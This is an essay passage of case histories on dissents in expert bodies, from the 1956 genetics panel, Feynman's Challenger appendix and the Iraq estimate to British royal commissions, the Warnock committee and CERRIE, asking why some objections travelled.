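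The comparison is also biased towards leaving. The Bundestag's 71 Sondervoten can all be counted, including the unremarkable ones, but nobody has a list of the experts who quietly stopped attending a panel's meetings or resigned with a polite letter about other commitments. Metzinger and the Axon board are well known because journalists took an interest in them, so the comparison mostly omits departures that failed every check.

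## Case histories from the National Academies and other American expert bodies

American expert bodies have printed dissents for decades, long enough to trace what happened to a few of them well after the reports were published. The cases below also include a dissent that was never filed and one that appeared in a secret report but not in its public version.

### The National Academies' rule on dissent

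National Academies staff and a study's sponsor agree on the statement of task, which sets the committee's question, before anyone picks the members, and the sponsor gets no chance to suggest changes to the report, according to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies. The committee hears evidence mostly in public and debates its findings in private. Until publication, members may tell outsiders little more than what the study is about, who is paying for it and who is on the committee, so a member who is losing an argument can't take it to a newspaper while the text can still be changed.

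Rules that the National Academies gave to committees and reviewers in the 2000s let any member write a dissent as "a final recourse". The dissent can be up to 5,000 words long, which is also the usual limit for a report's summary. It goes in an appendix, and the introduction and table of contents must mention it, but the summary doesn't have to.

The dissent has to be ready before outside review because reviewers read it as part of the draft. They can then press the majority on the points it raises while the majority can still change its text. The dissenter also gets the reviewers' comments but, unlike the committee, doesn't have to answer them in writing. This saves a lone volunteer some work, but it also means the dissent is reviewed less rigorously than the text it disputes.

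A dissent may not go beyond the statement of task, misrepresent the majority or contain "other inaccuracies". The chair of the Academies' Report Review Committee settles questions about these limits, which is fairer than leaving them to the chair of the divided committee. But many dissents are about facts, and a Review Committee chair who agrees with the majority could treat the dissent's main claim as an inaccuracy.

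Under the same guidance, committees should not accept weak conclusions for the sake of unanimity, but dissent is expected only "on rare occasion". The Academies don't seem to publish a count of dissents. They were producing 200 to 300 reports a year at the time, so a hypothetical rate of one dissent per hundred reports would have meant two or three a year.

Members also have an institutional reason to agree. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) includes a standard notice that a consensus report represents the Academies' position on its task. Ruiz would be disagreeing with the institution as well as with her colleagues.

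The National Academies' current review guidelines don't mention dissent, although reviewers still check that a report considers "alternative viewpoints". The right to dissent may remain in another document, but a reviewer who read only these guidelines wouldn't know about it.

### The geneticists of 1956

In the mid-1950s, after fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public, the National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how much radiation people could receive without harming their descendants. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, chaired the panel. It recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 roentgens (an old unit of radiation) to the reproductive organs from man-made sources by age 30.

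The members agreed that any dose of radiation causes some mutations and that nearly all the detectable ones are harmful, but they disagreed about how to measure the harm. One member, Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, argued for counting new mutations. He reasoned that a harmful mutation stays in the population until it makes someone die early or have fewer children. A mild mutation lasts longer and handicaps more people, so it may eventually do as much damage as a severe one. On this view, the number of new mutations measures the total damage.

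Many of the other panel members disliked Muller's count, which gives a mutation that kills an early embryo the same weight as one that leaves a child disabled for life. James Crow, a member of the panel, later wrote that they thought it misleading to equate human welfare with reproductive fitness, according to *Of Epistemes and Insects*. They preferred to estimate how many people would be born with visible defects.

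The panel printed both kinds of estimate. One was that an extra 10 roentgens to every generation would lead to about 50,000 more children with inherited defects in the first generation, and eventually about 500,000 more in each. For the other, six of the geneticists calculated how many mutations the next generation would inherit if the whole US population received a single dose of 10 roentgens. Four of their best guesses were close to 5 million, and the other two were within a factor of two of that. But the six put their uncertainty at about a factor of ten in either direction, so the true number could have been anywhere from about 500,000 to 50 million.

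This reports the disagreement fairly well. A careful reader could learn that there were two methods and that some geneticists considered the count of mutations not very meaningful, but not which members held that view. The panel also insisted several times that geneticists were unanimous about the danger, which probably left a stronger impression than the hundredfold range did. The close agreement among the six best guesses was not very reassuring, since all six were extrapolated from mice and fruit flies.

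Some critics who have studied the panel's papers say that members' private estimates varied far more widely, and that the panel withheld these estimates because they would have undermined its recommendation. Others who have examined the record deny that the panel hid any estimates. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty describes how experts may publicly endorse a position as "jointly accepted". Readers in 1956 could not tell such acceptance from belief.

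Most of the public read a popular version of the report, which the Academy released on 12 June 1956. The Academy sent it to every public library in the country and got it onto the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) quotes letters in which four panel members, including Muller, said that the panel had never approved this version. Staff of *Scientific American* had written it, and Weaver had accepted it in a hurry, apparently because a British report was due out on the same day.

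The geneticists had written in their own report that "practically all" detectable mutations from radiation were harmful. The popular version called human mutations with observable effects "universally harmful". Muller, who took the dangers of radiation seriously, considered this an "unpardonable overstatement".

But he wrote that in a private letter in February 1960. The four members objected then because an Academy official had copied sentences from the popular version into the draft of a new report. They got the sentences removed and added a recent finding by one of them, William Russell, that mice can repair some of the damage when they receive radiation slowly. Their objections changed the draft, which they still controlled, within days or weeks, but the 1956 text stayed as it was.

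Calabrese and Giordano suspect that the members kept quiet because of money, since Weaver had told them he would fight for a large amount of Rockefeller funding for genetics. They admit that this is speculation. It's at least as likely that the members didn't want a public quarrel over an exaggeration of something they believed. Calabrese has also long opposed the linear model, which assumes that harm from radiation is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. US regulators adopted that model after the 1956 report. The two want the Academy to retract the report. But Little, Vaillant and colleagues, replying to another of Calabrese's attacks, point out that the model now used in radiation protection isn't based on the data Russell gave the panel. A retraction is unlikely in any case, because the National Academies' policy is not to remove or revise past reports, apart from minor corrections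 soon after publication.

The 1956 panel fails the first of the five checks because no member filed a dissent. There was therefore nothing to print, report in the newspapers or answer.

A later Academies committee on radiation did better. In 1980 its members split over how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. The chair, Edward Radford, thought the majority's curve understated the risk of low doses, Harald Rossi thought it overstated the risk, and the Academies printed both dissents. Ten years later, the next committee to take up the question had revised estimates of the doses atomic bomb survivors had received, and it chose a straight line for most cancers, much as Radford had wanted. The new data would probably have led it there without him, but readers of the 1980 report could see which assumption was in dispute and what difference it made.

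### Two dissenters on car safety

Since the 1970s, the US corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) standards have set a legal minimum for the average fuel economy of each carmaker's new vehicles. Congress asked the Academies to evaluate the standards, and the committee wrote its report in under six months, according to the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm. The report came out in draft in July 2001 and in final form in 2002.

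The majority found that cars had become smaller and lighter in the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly because of the standards, and that this had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. Two members rejected the estimate: David Greene, a transport researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller, a former Wall Street analyst of the car industry. Their dissent is Appendix A of the report. The executive summary attributes the estimate to all but two members and directs readers to the appendix in a footnote, which is more than the rules required.

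In the appendix, published by the National Academies, Greene and Keller accept that in a crash between a heavy car and a light one, the people in the light car are worse off. In a head-on collision, the changes in speed that the two cars undergo are in inverse proportion to their masses:

Δv₁ / Δv₂ = m₂ / m₁

The risk of death rises with about the fourth power of the change in speed. If one car weighs twice as much as the other, people in the lighter car are about 2⁴, or 16, times as likely to die as those in the heavier one. But if both cars lose 10% of their weight, the ratio of their weights stays the same, and so do the changes in speed. Because the risk in these crashes depends on how unequal the cars' weights are, the danger of being in the lighter car does not imply that a lighter fleet is more dangerous.

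Greene and Keller's other objection was statistical. Younger drivers tend to have smaller cars, and small cars are more common in cities, where more pedestrians die. A study that doesn't fully correct for such differences may attribute deaths to the size of the car when the driver or the location was the cause. They considered the best available study to be Charles Kahane's, done at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets the standards. Using Kahane's figures, they calculated how annual deaths would change if all cars and light trucks became 10% lighter.

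| Type of crash | Change in annual deaths |
|---|---|
| Between cars and light trucks | +26 |
| With heavy trucks | +255 |
| With pedestrians and cyclists | −265 |
| Rollovers | +339 |
| With fixed objects | +491 |
| Total | +846 |

The total is embarrassing for a dissent that calls the effect unmeasurable, and the dissenters deserve credit for printing it. They argued that nearly all of the increase comes from single-vehicle crashes, where there is the least physical reason to expect it. A car's tendency to roll over depends on its width and the height of its centre of gravity, and official measurements of stability showed no link to weight among cars or among light trucks. Crash tests against a fixed barrier showed no link to weight either. A heavier car is more likely to knock down a tree or a pole instead of being stopped by it, but the dissenters put that effect at about 100 deaths a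 year. They suspected that much of the rest was due to drivers, and called Kahane's result "suspect, though not necessarily wrong".

They argued convincingly that the effect was uncertain, but less convincingly that it might be zero. They also ran a regression on national data from 1966 to 1999 and found no significant relationship between fuel economy and road deaths. But the majority's estimate amounts to only a few percent of all road deaths in 1993, and a change of that size would be easy to miss in national totals.

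Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a member of the National Research Council committee, could have replied for the majority. Greene and Keller had named one of his papers among those that did too little to correct for confounding. Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher whose book they had cited for several of their figures, replied in *Does CAFE Kill?*, remarks published by a think tank that opposed the standards. He called the majority's findings sensible and Greene "an environmental zealot". He also presented the majority's estimate as a number of deaths "a year", although the committee had calculated it for 1993 alone.

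Charles Lave, a committee member who hadn't dissented, gave a very different impression of the same report in Access Magazine, writing that the panel had found "safety-enhancing" improvements in fuel economy to be possible. A politician could cite either version, and both are defensible, because the deaths resulted from past downsizing and the committee expected future savings to come mostly from better technology.

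Regulators took up the majority's warning first. In its rule, NHTSA (2009) cited the report for the view that raising the standards significantly without reforming them would harm safety. It chose to set a target for each vehicle according to its footprint, the area between its wheels. Under such a rule, a carmaker gains little from shrinking its cars but can still make them lighter. The majority could welcome this as protection against downsizing. It also fits the dissent, which argued that Kahane's data couldn't separate weight from size and that manufacturers had shown they could take 10% to 30% off a car's weight without making it smaller.

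Researchers then spent years separating the two. Regulators cited the results of one of them, Van Auken, when they evaluated footprint standards. By 2015 another Academies committee thought that making vehicles lighter without making them smaller, mostly by taking weight from the heaviest ones, would probably make the roads safer. That view is much closer to Greene and Keller's than to the 2002 majority's, though it concerns a different policy from the one that produced the small cars of the 1970s. The argument came back in 2018, when the Trump administration proposed to relax the standards in what it called the Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient Vehicles Rule.

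Greene followed up the dissent with further work. Gordon, Greene and colleagues (2007), in *Sipping Fuel and Saving Lives*, a report based on a workshop of experts, argued that fuel economy could rise without loss of safety. *Effect of Fuel Economy*, a paper from Oak Ridge, reexamined the national statistics. It is impossible to say how much the appendix contributed to the later change of view, because Kahane had pointed out the problem of weight and size before the dissenters did.

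### Feynman's appendix

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. He signed the commission's report but also wrote a separate text on the shuttle's reliability, which the commission printed as Appendix F. The appendix was closer to an Australian senator's "additional comments" than to a dissent, because Feynman accepted the finding about the cause of the accident. He objected that the fault went much deeper.

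Feynman had asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. The answers ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman compared these estimates with the record of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought NASA might do better than 1 in 100 with great care, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the time.

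The appendix also explained how the managers had fooled themselves. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but only a third of the way through, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. The seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Surviving it on several flights did not show that the next flight would be safe, just as surviving the first shot in Russian roulette does not show that the second will be.

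According to his memoir, Feynman got this printed by telling the chair, former secretary of state William Rogers, to take Feynman's name off the report unless the commission published the text as written and dropped a final recommendation praising NASA. They compromised by turning the praise into a "concluding thought" and printing the text with the other appendices, in a separate volume from the main report. Feynman had this leverage because he was by then famous well beyond physics. At a televised hearing in February, he had put a piece of the seal material in a glass of ice water and shown that it lost its resilience in the cold.

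Appendix F was published in a separate volume of technical appendices, about the least prominent place in a report, but this did not limit its reach. The press covered it, engineering courses still assign it, and its last sentence, which warns that "nature cannot be fooled", is much better known than anything in the main report.

The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68 flights. Two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they rule out 1 in 100,000. NASA later estimated that the risk on the earliest flights had been about 1 in 10.

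After Appendix F, NASA gradually started to calculate the probability of failure the way Feynman wanted, though other reviewers were urging the same change. Then in 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to regard it as acceptable because the shuttles had survived. NASA had reasoned the same way about the seals, and surely everyone there had since heard of Appendix F.

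### The State Department and Iraq

In October 2002, days before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the US intelligence agencies finished a joint estimate of the country's weapons. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a small office with no spies of its own, didn't think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing "an integrated and comprehensive approach to acquire nuclear weapons".

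Much of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The bureau thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the Energy Department's experts, who knew most about centrifuges, also doubted that they were for the nuclear programme. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

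The agencies treated the bureau fairly well inside the classified estimate. It had its own statement, in its own words and under its own name, and the opening summary referred to it. But the uranium objection ended up in a box about 60 pages from the passage on uranium, apparently by mistake.

The public got a shorter paper on 4 October. It said that most specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium but that "some believe" they were for conventional weapons. It left out the formal dissent, so readers didn't learn that the doubters included the department with the most expertise in centrifuges. The same passage stated that "all intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". That was just about defensible, since the bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted them and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But the passage didn't mention that the bureau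 saw no compelling case for a full programme.

Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room, but by most accounts only a handful of senators went beyond the summary. The White House also had the full estimate. When officials released parts of it in July 2003, one said that the president and the national security adviser "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document".

After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and hadn't restarted it. The dissent became famous, and in 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to have a process for alternative analysis. The bureau eventually did well on four of the five checks, but too late to affect the decision the estimate was for. It had also largely gone along with the other agencies on chemical and biological weapons, where they were all wrong.

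### An official report for the critics

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report on climate change written entirely by five authors who doubt the mainstream view, with no majority text beside it. One of the five was Ross McKitrick, co-author of the faulty papers on the hockey stick graph. If the five had been a minority on an Academies committee, they would have had 5,000 words in an appendix.

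The Environmental Protection Agency relied heavily on it to justify a proposal to repeal its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health, according to Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. The Academies responded in September with a self-funded report. Its 16 authors concluded that the 2009 finding was correct and that the evidence had since grown stronger.

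The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose the department's authors, who published their draft before asking for public comments and didn't name their reviewers. The Academies asked for comments first and considered input from more than 200 people and organisations. Their committee included a former Chevron fellow and a former consultant to oil and gas companies, and one of the reviewers had run the federal weather and ocean agency during the first Trump administration. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the study as the work of activists, though a Republican committee chair in the House of Representatives called it "a blatant partisan act" before it appeared.

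A federal judge, William Young, also rebuked the department for preparing its report in secret. The department had argued that the transparency law for advisory committees didn't apply because the report was only a review of published research. Young found that the report plainly gave advice, but he refused to stop the agency from considering it.

The five critics got further on the checks within two months than Greene and Keller did in years. Officials published their view in full, newspapers covered it, a regulator used it and the country's leading scientific body replied. Yet readers were worse off than with an ordinary dissent, because they had to find a second report from another institution to see how most climate scientists would respond.

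### Why some objections travelled

| Case | The claim | Where it appeared | Who made it | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics panel, 1956 | "Universally harmful" is an overstatement | Private letters in 1960 | Four members, including a Nobel laureate | A corrected draft in 1960 |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | The risk is about 1 in 100, not 1 in 100,000 | Appendix in a separate volume | A Nobel laureate known from television | Second shuttle lost in 2003 |
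| Fuel economy, 2002 | The effect on deaths is unknown and may be zero | Appendix, with a footnote in the summary | A transport researcher and an industry analyst | Studies that separated weight from size |
| Iraq, 2002 | No compelling case for a full nuclear programme | Classified estimate, including its summary | A small government bureau | No programme found |
| Climate, 2025 | The mainstream view overstates the danger | A report of its own | Five authors whom the energy secretary chose | Rebuttal by the Academies |

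Placement mattered less than one might expect. Appendix F had the worst position of the printed dissents and became the most famous, while the Iraq dissent was in the summary and still did not reach the people who were voting. The damage occurred when someone else rewrote the text for a wider audience. *Scientific American* changed "practically all" to "universally", and the public paper on Iraq changed a named agency to "some". In both cases the experts who would have objected had no say over the new wording. A right to an annex does little to prevent this unless it also covers the popular version, and the published rules of the AI panels don't extend it to that version.

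Numbers helped dissenters only when they were easy to remember and test. Feynman had two such figures, and every launch would test them. Greene and Keller had plenty of numbers, but they concluded that nobody knew the answer, which is harder to put in a headline than 2,600 deaths. This is a handicap on AI panels, where a sensible dissenter will often think the majority is overconfident rather than wrong in a particular direction. They might do better to follow Radford, who named the disputed assumption and worked out what changed without it.

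A dissenter's standing helps less than one might expect. Muller, like Feynman, had a Nobel Prize, but it had no effect outside the Academy because he complained in private. Feynman objected in public and was willing to withdraw his name. The public paper didn't mention the Energy Department's centrifuge experts, who had the best claim of anyone to be believed about the tubes.

Later events explain much of these dissents' fame but little of their influence. The Iraq dissent became well known only when it was too late, and the loss of *Columbia* made Feynman look prescient by showing how little NASA had learned from him. The five climate authors didn't have to wait for events, because the government that chose them already wanted to use what they wrote.

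## Case histories from royal commissions and British inquiries

British governments have long sent difficult questions to royal commissions, which are temporary committees that ministers appoint in the name of the Crown to investigate a subject and recommend action. The members may be judges, trade unionists, clergymen or professors. Governments appointed some 388 commissions between 1830 and 1900 but only 37 between 1945 and 2000, according to the Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions*. Harold Wilson complained that they "take minutes and waste years", though he appointed ten of them as prime minister.

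Members often disagreed and could record their dissent in several ways. Someone who accepted most of a report could sign it with a reservation, as two members of the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance did in 1926 when they concurred with the majority but warned against unnecessary public spending. Someone who rejected the report could decline to sign and write a minority report, which the government printed with the main one. According to British History Online's *Introduction* (1984) to a register of commission officials, this freedom to dissent made it less likely that a quarrel would paralyse a commission. Even so, in 1868 two of the three members of a commission on river pollution fell out so badly that the home secretary revoked the commission and appointed a new one.

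Members could also attach many reservations to a single report. Eighteen members signed the majority report of the labour commission of the 1890s, but 12 members added observations or minor dissents, according to British History Online's *List of commissions and officials*. Five others wrote two minority reports between them. The register for the next decade, British History Online's *List of commissions and officials* (1995), includes a commission on wartime food supplies. All its members signed the report, but only three, including the Prince of Wales, did so without a reservation. With so many reservations, readers must have had trouble working out which ones mattered.

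Scientific panels mostly assess what is true, but a commission recommends policy, so it also has to weigh values. Some commissioners have found this uncomfortable. In 1966 six members of a royal commission on the penal system resigned, apparently because they thought there was too little research to support a comprehensive report. The government replaced the commission with an advisory council that was supposed to work more scientifically. McConville argues in *Committees of Inquiry and Penal Policy in England* that the council was no better at avoiding moral and political commitments, and that some people came to see it as lending expert authority to debatable judgements.

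Commissioners may dissent about evidence or about values. A minister can adopt a dissent about values without showing that the majority made a mistake, but adopting one about evidence means assuming that the majority is wrong.

### The Poor Law commission

Under the Poor Law, locally elected boards of guardians used local taxes to support people who had nothing, often in workhouses that were deliberately unpleasant. The royal commission of 1905 to 1909 had 18 members when it reported. Fourteen signed the majority report on England and Wales, five of whom added their own memoranda. The other four signed a minority report: the social investigator Beatrice Webb, the future Labour leader George Lansbury, the trade unionist Francis Chandler and the clergyman Russell Wakefield. Webb's husband Sidney, who wasn't a member, wrote much of it. The commission also produced a majority and a minority report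 on Ireland, and one member, Arthur Downes, signed neither because he knew too little about Irish affairs.

The majority and the minority both wanted to abolish the boards of guardians and the general workhouse. The majority wanted to give all of the boards' work to a single new authority in each county or large town, which would work closely with charities. The minority wanted health authorities to look after the sick, education authorities to look after children, and a national ministry to find work for the unemployed. They disagreed partly about the evidence, since the minority thought poverty had mainly social causes and the majority put more weight on the character of the poor. They also disagreed about how much the state owed to people in need.

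The Webbs published their report separately from the government volume in a cheap edition, lectured on it around the country and founded a campaign that attracted thousands of members. In July 1910 the MP J. D. Rees asked in the House of Commons whether ministers could stop minority reports from "assuming more importance than Majority Reports", according to Hansard (1910), the official record of debates.

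Rees was joining an exchange about an official committee that had proposed restrictions on minority reports. Another MP, Josiah Wedgwood, complained that the restrictions would have suppressed the Poor Law minority report. A week later the minister, Charles Masterman, replied that the committee seemed to want minority reports of "reasonable length", and that the main purpose of a royal commission was collective investigation (Hansard 1910). The Poor Law minority report ran to hundreds of pages, far longer than the 5,000 words that the National Academies later allowed their dissenters.

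The campaign failed in the short term. The Liberal government opened labour exchanges, which both reports had recommended, but adopted neither plan for the Poor Law. Having two rival schemes probably made it easier to choose neither. In 1911 the government introduced national insurance against sickness and unemployment, which Beatrice Webb opposed because it paid people who fell ill instead of preventing illness. The boards of guardians survived until 1930, when councils took over their work under an arrangement at least as close to the majority's plan as to Webb's.

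The minority report's reputation grew after the Second World War, when admirers began to see it as an early blueprint for the welfare state. William Beveridge, whose 1942 report was the basis for much of the new system, had known the Webbs since the time of the commission and acknowledged a debt to them. Historians have been more cautious about the minority report's influence. Beveridge built the system on contributory insurance, which Beatrice Webb had opposed. The minority also proposed detaining some men who refused to work, which admirers of the report seldom mention. The dissent clearly kept an argument about the causes of poverty in circulation for decades, but it is much harder to identify a law that Parliament would not have passed without it.

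### The Warnock committee on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee of 16, under the philosopher Mary Warnock, what the law should allow. This was a departmental committee of inquiry, which ministers appoint without involving the Crown, but it worked much like a royal commission. Its 1984 report ended with three expressions of dissent.

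| Question | Majority | Dissent | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on human embryos | Allow it under licence for 14 days after fertilisation | Three members would have banned it | Allowed it in 1990, with the 14-day limit |
| Creating embryos for research | Allow it | Four more members objected, so the vote was nine to seven | Allowed it under licence in 1990 |
| Surrogacy agencies | Make them illegal, including non-profit ones | Two members wanted to allow some under licence | Banned only commercial agencies, in 1985 |

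Printing the two dissents on research separately was useful because a minister could see that 13 of the 16 members supported some research but only nine supported creating embryos for it. A single note that seven members objected to the majority's policy on research would have hidden that four of them accepted experiments on embryos left over from fertility treatment.

No experiment could have settled these disputes. The 14-day limit falls just before the first trace of a body plan appears in the embryo, but biological evidence can't settle whether an embryo deserves protection from then on or from fertilisation. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock recalls that the committee's moral hesitations began when a third person, such as a sperm donor or a surrogate mother, took part in the treatment.

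In October 1984 the government told the House of Lords that it had set aside a period for public debate because the committee was divided over embryo research and surrogacy (Hansard 1984). A private member's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early Commons vote in 1985 but ran out of time. The government later drafted two alternative clauses, one allowing research and one banning it, and gave MPs a free vote. In April 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

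The opponents of all research had about 35% of the vote in the Commons, compared with 19% on the committee. The three members' dissent was a warning that many people would object, but it understated how many. The Progress Educational Trust's *meeting mary warnock* credits the committee with the 14-day rule. The law that followed was still in place in 2022, with amendments, according to the law professor Emma Cave.

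The two dissenters on surrogacy got part of what they wanted. The majority had recommended making it a crime for agencies or health professionals to provide surrogacy services, as a minister told the Commons in July 1984 (Hansard (1984)). Parliament didn't criminalise non-profit agencies, but it also didn't create the licensing system the dissenters wanted.

### Free personal care in England and Scotland

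The Royal Commission on Long Term Care had to decide who should pay when old people could no longer wash, dress or feed themselves. At the time, people with savings or a house had to use up most of that money before the state would pay. In 1999 all 12 members signed a report recommending that the state pay for everyone's personal care, while people in care homes would still contribute to their food and housing. Two members, Joel Joffe, a lawyer who chaired Oxfam, and David Lipsey, political editor of *The Economist*, attached a note of dissent.

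The health secretary, Frank Dobson, told the Commons on the day the report came out that the majority's plan would cost taxpayers between £800 million and £1.2 billion a year (Hansard (1999)). Joffe and Lipsey proposed a subsidy of £300 million instead, according to the New Statesman (2000). Poor people already received free care, so most of the extra money in the majority's plan would have gone to better-off people without buying any more care. The Health Foundation summarises the note as arguing that the money would do more good if the government spent it on better services. The dissenters also wanted to prioritise respite care, which gives relatives who look after someone at home a break.

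The two sides agreed about most of the facts. Mary Marshall, one of the majority, told HSJ, a magazine for health managers, that the commission's work was "remarkable in its near unanimity". The two sides disagreed about fairness. The majority asked why someone with Alzheimer's disease should face care charges that the health service would never impose on a hospital patient. Joffe and Lipsey thought it more important to put those with the least money and the greatest needs first.

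Dobson described the dissent several times in his statement, so Parliament heard about it along with the recommendations. When an MP asked about the report's appendices, he said he hadn't read them. Joffe and Lipsey were fortunate that their note was in the main volume.

In July 2000 the government rejected free personal care for England. It made nursing care free in nursing homes, ignored the value of a resident's house for the first three months and let people keep slightly more of their savings. The commission had costed similar measures as cheaper options. Scotland's new parliament, which was responsible for social care, chose the majority's plan and made personal care free for people aged 65 and over from July 2002.

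This is the closest to a natural comparison in the history of dissent on expert bodies. Two Labour-led governments received the same report and dissent and made opposite choices. But Scotland also differed in ways unrelated to the arguments. Labour governed there in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who wanted free care, the new parliament had reason to show that it could act differently from London, and free care would cost less there.

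The comparison can't show that the dissent changed England's decision, because the Treasury might well have refused to spend an extra £1 billion a year anyway. But the dissent did give English ministers a respectable argument from inside the commission. When asked about the subject in 2003, the health minister Stephen Ladyman said that free care for everyone wasn't "the best use of limited resources", according to Hansard's *long term care*. In the House of Lords that December, Lipsey similarly described the choice as one between free care for all and better care (Hansard (2003)).

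Ladyman was replying to a question about a statement that nine members of the commission had published that October. He confirmed that the government hadn't responded to it. In England, then, most of the commission's majority had to publish their views outside the official report.

Scotland's policy proved popular but expensive. Stewart Sutherland, who had chaired the commission, reviewed it in 2008 and found that councils were about £40 million a year short. In England, a 2011 review by the economist Andrew Dilnot recommended a lifetime limit on what anyone would have to pay. The Institute for Government considers this limit broadly the dissenters' position, and notes that the coalition government accepted it in modified form. Later governments kept postponing the limit, and in 2024 a Labour government cancelled it.

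Officials have learned from Scotland's experience what free care costs, but they can't determine from it whether taxpayers ought to provide that care for someone who owns an expensive house.

### A committee designed to disagree

In 2001 the environment minister, Michael Meacher, set up the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE). Internal emitters are radioactive substances that people breathe in or swallow. Safety limits for them relied largely on studies of atomic bomb survivors, most of whose radiation had come from outside the body in a single burst. Critics doubted that these studies could show what happens when a radioactive particle stays in the body for years.

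Meacher chose CERRIE's 12 members from opposing camps. They included people from the nuclear industry, the government's radiation protection board, environmental groups and universities. The strongest critics were Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign and Chris Busby of Green Audit, an environmental research group. In his foreword to *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* (Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, 2004), Meacher called CERRIE the first science committee he knew of to represent all the opposing views fully. The members were supposed to agree where they could and explain any remaining disagreements.

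The members of the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) met 16 times and held a three-day workshop, at a total cost of about £445,000 (Hansard, 2004). Most thought that existing estimates of the risk might be wrong by modest factors, up to about ten in some cases. Bramhall and Busby thought the true risk was hundreds of times higher for some man-made substances. One member thought low doses might be harmless or even beneficial. The chair of CERRIE's parent committee, the Committee on Medical Aspects of Radiation in the Environment (COMARE), attended every meeting as an observer. COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004) records the chair's impression that members at the extremes never changed their views, and that some were reluctant to consider any data except their own.

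When the members wrote their report, Bramhall and Busby asked to include a dissenting statement, and the committee agreed. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the members then negotiated over the wording for three months, until Bramhall and Busby told the others to accept their latest draft or have nothing. The magazine also cites a report in *The Times* that lawyers for the environment department had written to all 12 members, warning that they could be sued for defamation if they included the statement.

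The committee left it out. In its final report, which the magazine quotes, the committee said the drafts did not "adequately identify the reasons for the disagreement" and that its members, as scientists, had a duty not to publish incorrect statements of fact. Some members also did not want to make their employers legally liable for what the committee printed.

Only the last of these reasons was about the law. The Low Level Radiation Campaign's *Minority Report of CERRIE* gives a simpler explanation, that "last minute intimidation by Government lawyers" kept the dissent out. The Independent reported that Meacher, who had left the government in 2003, also accused its lawyers of trying to suppress the findings. But the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium's *CERRIE Fails to Find Agreement* says the scientists from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were among those who agreed to omit the statement.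 They had no obvious wish to protect the nuclear industry, although a threat of legal action would have worried them as much as anyone. The letters probably made a refusal more likely without being the only cause of it.

Bramhall and Busby had no right to a dissent that the other members didn't approve. Parliament had dealt with this problem in 1948, when it created a commission on monopolies. Ministers noticed that the bill would let the majority keep a minority's views out of a report, so they added a right for any member to have a dissent printed with its reasons (Hansard (1948)). Such a right wouldn't have removed the risk of a libel suit. Papers that Parliament orders to be published have been protected from such suits since 1840, but CERRIE published its own report, presumably without that protection.

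The official report left out the dissent, so the dissenters published their minority report themselves in September 2004. Despite its title, it was therefore a shadow report. It came out a month before the official report, so newspapers covered the objections before anyone could read the text they concerned. A minister had already called it "regrettable" that members were criticising the report and each other before publication (Hansard, 2004). The Irish environment minister asked Ireland's radiation institute to examine both reports, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2004).

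Meacher complained that the official report didn't explain why the members disagreed. COMARE partly agreed, but blamed the two dissenters for writing a long separate text instead of adding their reasons point by point. It pointed out that an earlier exercise for the Food Standards Agency had brought together industry and environmental groups and set out their disagreements clearly. The participants in that exercise hadn't been told to look for a consensus. CERRIE's members had to produce both an agreed text and a fair account of their disagreements, so they also had to agree on every sentence describing those disagreements.

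### Choosing and answering

MPs could settle the dispute over embryo research by voting, but not the factual question of how dangerous strontium is. Bramhall and Busby's case needed a reply, and COMARE published one on 20 October 2004, the day CERRIE's report came out.

One of the disputed ideas was Busby's "second event theory". Strontium-90 decays into yttrium-90, which is also radioactive and soon decays too. Busby argued that the first decay could leave a cell unusually sensitive, so that the second would do far more damage if it hit the cell soon afterwards. An outside review commissioned by CERRIE couldn't rule this out completely but found most of the evidence against it. The theory also had difficulty with particles that emit alpha radiation, because a cell would have to receive a lethal dose to get the second hit at the right time, and a dead cell can't turn into a cancer.

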